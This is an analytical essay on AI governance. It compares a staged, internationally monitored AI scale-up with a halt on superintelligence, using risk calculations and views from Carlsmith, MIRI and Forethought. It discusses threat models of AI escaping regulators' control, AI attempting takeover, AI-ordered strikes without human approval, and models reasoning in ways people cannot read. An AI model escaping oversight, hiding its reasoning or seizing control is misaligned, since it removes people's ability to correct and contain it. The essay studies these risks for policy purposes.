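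Nate Soares of MIRI, whom thezvi quotes, expects people who work with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and he doubts that people who had come so far would listen.

In an online debate with an advocate of a halt, a member of the AI Futures Project said that controlled AIs could plausibly, though not certainly, do the essential work. People might even be able to control AI that is moderately better than humans, especially if it is better only in certain fields. If this failed, governments under Plan A could stop and wait for ways to enhance human intelligence.

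Events in 2026 partly support MIRI's view, because AI has acquired dangerous hacking skills before good research judgement. But much safety work consists of tasks that people can check, such as attacking defences and repairing software, and AI already helps with these. The disagreement is largely about how much of the remaining safety work people can check.

During a halt, progress on alignment would have to come from something other than more capable AI. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, thinks human researchers are so few and slow that a hard version of the alignment problem would take them a very long time. Some people at MIRI would use a halt to make humans more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects biological methods of doing this to take more than a decade. Copying human brains into computers could produce faster researchers, but he cites an estimate that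 fewer than 500 people work directly on it. AI could speed up that research if the halt left people with AI capable enough to help.

### Is a halt simpler?

In the online debate, the advocate of a halt argued that a halt requires little beyond what Plan A requires, because under both plans governments have to find the chips, bring them together and inspect them. A government that had done all this would be only two or three steps from a halt.

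A halt would also spare regulators many difficult decisions. One critic of Plan A imagines an Indian company that changes its training data to make its AI smoother to use. Academics write to the American regulator that the model seems to have become smarter, although benchmarks show no improvement. The same office is handling complaints that a Brazilian AI is too persuasive and that a data centre in the ocean is harming fish. Another critic objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would monitor and threaten each other, but hardly explains how they would make decisions. Under a halt, inspectors would often only have to check whether a banned training run had taken place.

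Research is harder to police than training. A technique that helps a self-driving car learn faster may also help a general-purpose model, so officials would have to decide which experiments to allow. They would also have to find the secret ones. Carlsmith points to the Soviet Union, which ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite the treaty banning such weapons. He thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that no one was doing secret AI research anywhere would itself be frightening. Plan A largely avoids this problem by letting researchers publish their algorithms, though it would then require stopping people from using the dangerous ones.

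Someone must also judge when a halt may end. The AI Futures Project member said that once an international body starts approving new AI, the world is more or less back in Plan A. The advocate of a halt largely agreed, and would leave the criteria to people who will know more by then. That makes sense for the technical details, but governments would still need to build an institution that could apply the criteria.

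Carlsmith explains why this would be difficult between rivals. A national regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to its competitors. But if an international body employed both Americans and Chinese, each government would expect its secrets to reach the other's hidden projects. This problem arises at the first step of a staged scale-up unless frontier research is already public, whereas a halt postpones it.

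### How long a halt could last

Carlsmith argues that whether a country gains by racing depends on what its rival does, though many people assume it always gains. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if the country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, the country has good reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so both may prefer to wait.

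On these figures, a government that cared only about extinction and was sure to win any race should hold back unless it thought its rival was more than 80% likely to rush. A government that also feared its rival winning would rush at a lower probability, and one that did not believe in the danger might rush whatever it expected its rival to do. Trust between the two governments is therefore very important, and a new president or party leader could destroy it.

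Secret research would increasingly threaten the agreement over time. Carlsmith calculates that, at the recent pace of algorithmic progress, a hidden project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up with the halted frontier in a little over two years. Progress would probably be slower during a halt, because fewer people would work on AI, with fewer chips for experiments. Carlsmith thinks chip controls could hold for at least a few years but doubts they would last for decades.

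Governments could go further and dismantle the chip factories. Scher and colleagues say a country might then need ten years or more to rebuild the means to make superintelligence. They chose a more permissive treaty to preserve the safe uses of AI and make agreement more likely. Someone from the AI Futures Project thought dismantling the factories might be at least as good as Plan A, but warned that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips might give a country the lead in a world that had stopped making them, whereas it would give little advantage in a world full of huge data centres.

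Leaders may also grow impatient because of their age. A participant in the online debate feared that politicians over 50 would privately accept a substantial risk of extinction for a chance that superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. This is speculation, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom has analysed the same trade-off and, according to Carlsmith, finds that a delay of more than a few years is rarely worthwhile if only people alive today count.

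Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations. He assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that other existential threats, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, pose a yearly risk of about 0.1% to civilisation. A further year's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He expects the first few years of safety research to achieve this easily, but later years may not. Over 30 years, the other threats would add up to a risk of about 3%. He therefore warns against halting until someone can formally prove that AI is safe.

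### Computing power that builds up

If an agreement breaks down, the race may resume with far more computing power than before. Tom Davidson makes this objection to the plan in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

Under Plan A, the world's stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The effects multiply:

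| When the deal breaks down | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours |

Knowledge would also accumulate, because researchers would publish algorithms that regulators then judged too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could start using all of them at once. By then, many more countries and companies would have enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion.

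How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion was 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to avoid. One reviewer of the plan replies that speed may matter less than how much people know about alignment when the explosion starts, and that this knowledge would grow during the hold.

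Under Plan A, governments would respond to a violation by destroying the computing capacity built after the deal. Each country's new data centres would be within its rival's reach and would stop working without regular coded messages from that rival. Forethought describes three ways this could fail. Inspectors might need several days to notice a violation, and the intelligence explosion could be over by then. The country that broke the deal might have disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to protect its data centres. Or the other side might decide not to strike.

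Davidson worries most about the last. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. The factories and robots that could quickly replace the chips would have to be destroyed too, which would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

China might also weaken its own position. In the scenario for 2040, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States, but it would have a tenth as much if only the older chips in storage survived. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation. Here, the same fear would discourage China from carrying out the attack on which the deal depends.

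Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could order the strikes without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but it would give AI the power to destroy most of the economy, under a plan that exists because people do not yet trust AI.

Davidson's other, more attractive suggestion is that governments could freeze the supply of chips and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If this went badly, they could add chips later, which would be much easier than destroying chips that the economy had come to depend on. But algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and efficient new designs may reason in ways people cannot read. He is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with this one.

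The objection also applies to some halts. MIRI's treaty tracks new chips but lets factories keep making them, so a breakdown after twenty years could also start a very fast race. The treaty's ban on research would at least keep dangerous algorithms from accumulating, if governments could enforce it.

### The case for no brake

Some critics reject both plans because they do not expect superintelligence soon, or doubt it would be so powerful. The writer Timothy B. Lee, quoted by thezvi, sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who do not. Others think the market can handle alignment, or point to failed predictions that AI would replace radiologists. Although thezvi disagrees, he accepts that anyone who believes superintelligence is far away should oppose Plan A.

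If Lee is right that an AI trying to take control would almost always fail, however clever it was, both plans would delay useful technology for little benefit. The hacks of 2026 do not refute him, because breaking into companies is much easier than overpowering a society. But his view is also a forecast about systems that nobody has built. Carlsmith replies that the position of those who oppose restraint amounts to "our plan is to die" if they concede that humanity might need restraint to survive.

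If a government is unsure about Lee's view, a staged scale-up would suit it better than a long halt. Scaling up would carry some risk, but it would produce evidence about stronger models, and regulators could move faster if those models proved easy to contain. A halt would produce little of that evidence.

### Comparing the risks

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the choice between scaling up in stages and halting depends on *m*, the chance that regulators mistakenly approve a system that escapes control. This is different from the chance of misalignment.

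Suppose that a halt has a 40% chance of collapsing into a race, that the race carries a 60% risk of catastrophe, and that a halt that lasts leaves a 10% risk. The total risk of halting is

40% × 60% + 60% × 10% = 30%.

Suppose also that a successful scale-up leaves a 10% risk and that a misjudgement always ends in catastrophe. The risk of scaling up is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × 10%.

Scaling up in stages is safer than halting only if its total risk is below 30%. This requires *m*, the chance of at least one wrong approval that isn't caught in time, to be below about 22%. If a regulator has a 2% chance of wrongly approving each of 15 steps, *m* is 26% and the total risk is 33%, so halting is safer. If inspectors catch half of the mistakes in time, *m* falls to 14% and the total risk to 23%, so scaling up is safer. Fairly small improvements in oversight can therefore change which option is safer.

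So far, the calculation has assumed that nobody makes a fatal mistake when ending the halt, which favours halting. If there is a 10% chance of such a mistake, the risk of halting rises to 35%, and scaling up is safer whenever *m* is below 28%. If people are as likely to misjudge the end of a halt as to misjudge a scale-up, that limit rises to 56%. Advocates of a halt would reply that decades of research should make a mistake less likely.

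The calculation also favours the scale-up by assuming that it never collapses. If it has a chance *c* of collapsing into a race with risk *r*, its total risk is

*c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × (*m* + (1 − *m*) × 10%).

The table gives the highest *m* at which scaling up is still safer than the original 30%:

| Chance that the staged plan collapses | Race risk 40% | Race risk 60% | Race risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
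| 0% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 20% | 19% | 14% | 8% |
| 30% | 17% | 8% | Never safer |
| 40% | 15% | Never safer | Never safer |

The 40% column represents the hope that safety research done before the collapse would make the race less dangerous, and the 80% column represents Davidson's fear that accumulated chips would make it more dangerous. If both plans are equally likely to collapse into equally dangerous races, scaling up has no advantage left to offset the chance of misjudgement.

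An agreement to halt may be more likely to collapse than an agreement to scale up in stages, because a halt might have to last much longer. Suppose that either agreement has a 50% chance of failing in each decade, that a staged scale-up takes ten years, and that a halt takes thirty because people have to do the research with weaker AI. The halt then has an 87.5% chance of collapsing. With a race risk of 60% for both plans, the halt's total risk is 54%, and scaling up is safer if *m* is below 42%. If accumulated chips raise the race risk to 80% for the staged plan alone, scaling up is safer only if *m* is below 19%. If the halt also needs only ten years, scaling up is never safer. The choice therefore depends on how much time capable AI would save as well as on how often regulators would be wrong.

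Governments can start before settling these numbers. MIRI also proposes to introduce its treaty in stages, beginning with measures to build confidence and transparency, and both plans require governments to find and monitor chips. Soares thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to halt. But that evidence could come after stronger models already exist and much of the economy depends on them. Governments that begin with a scale-up would therefore need to agree in advance which results would make them stop, and keep the number of chips low enough that they could still stop.
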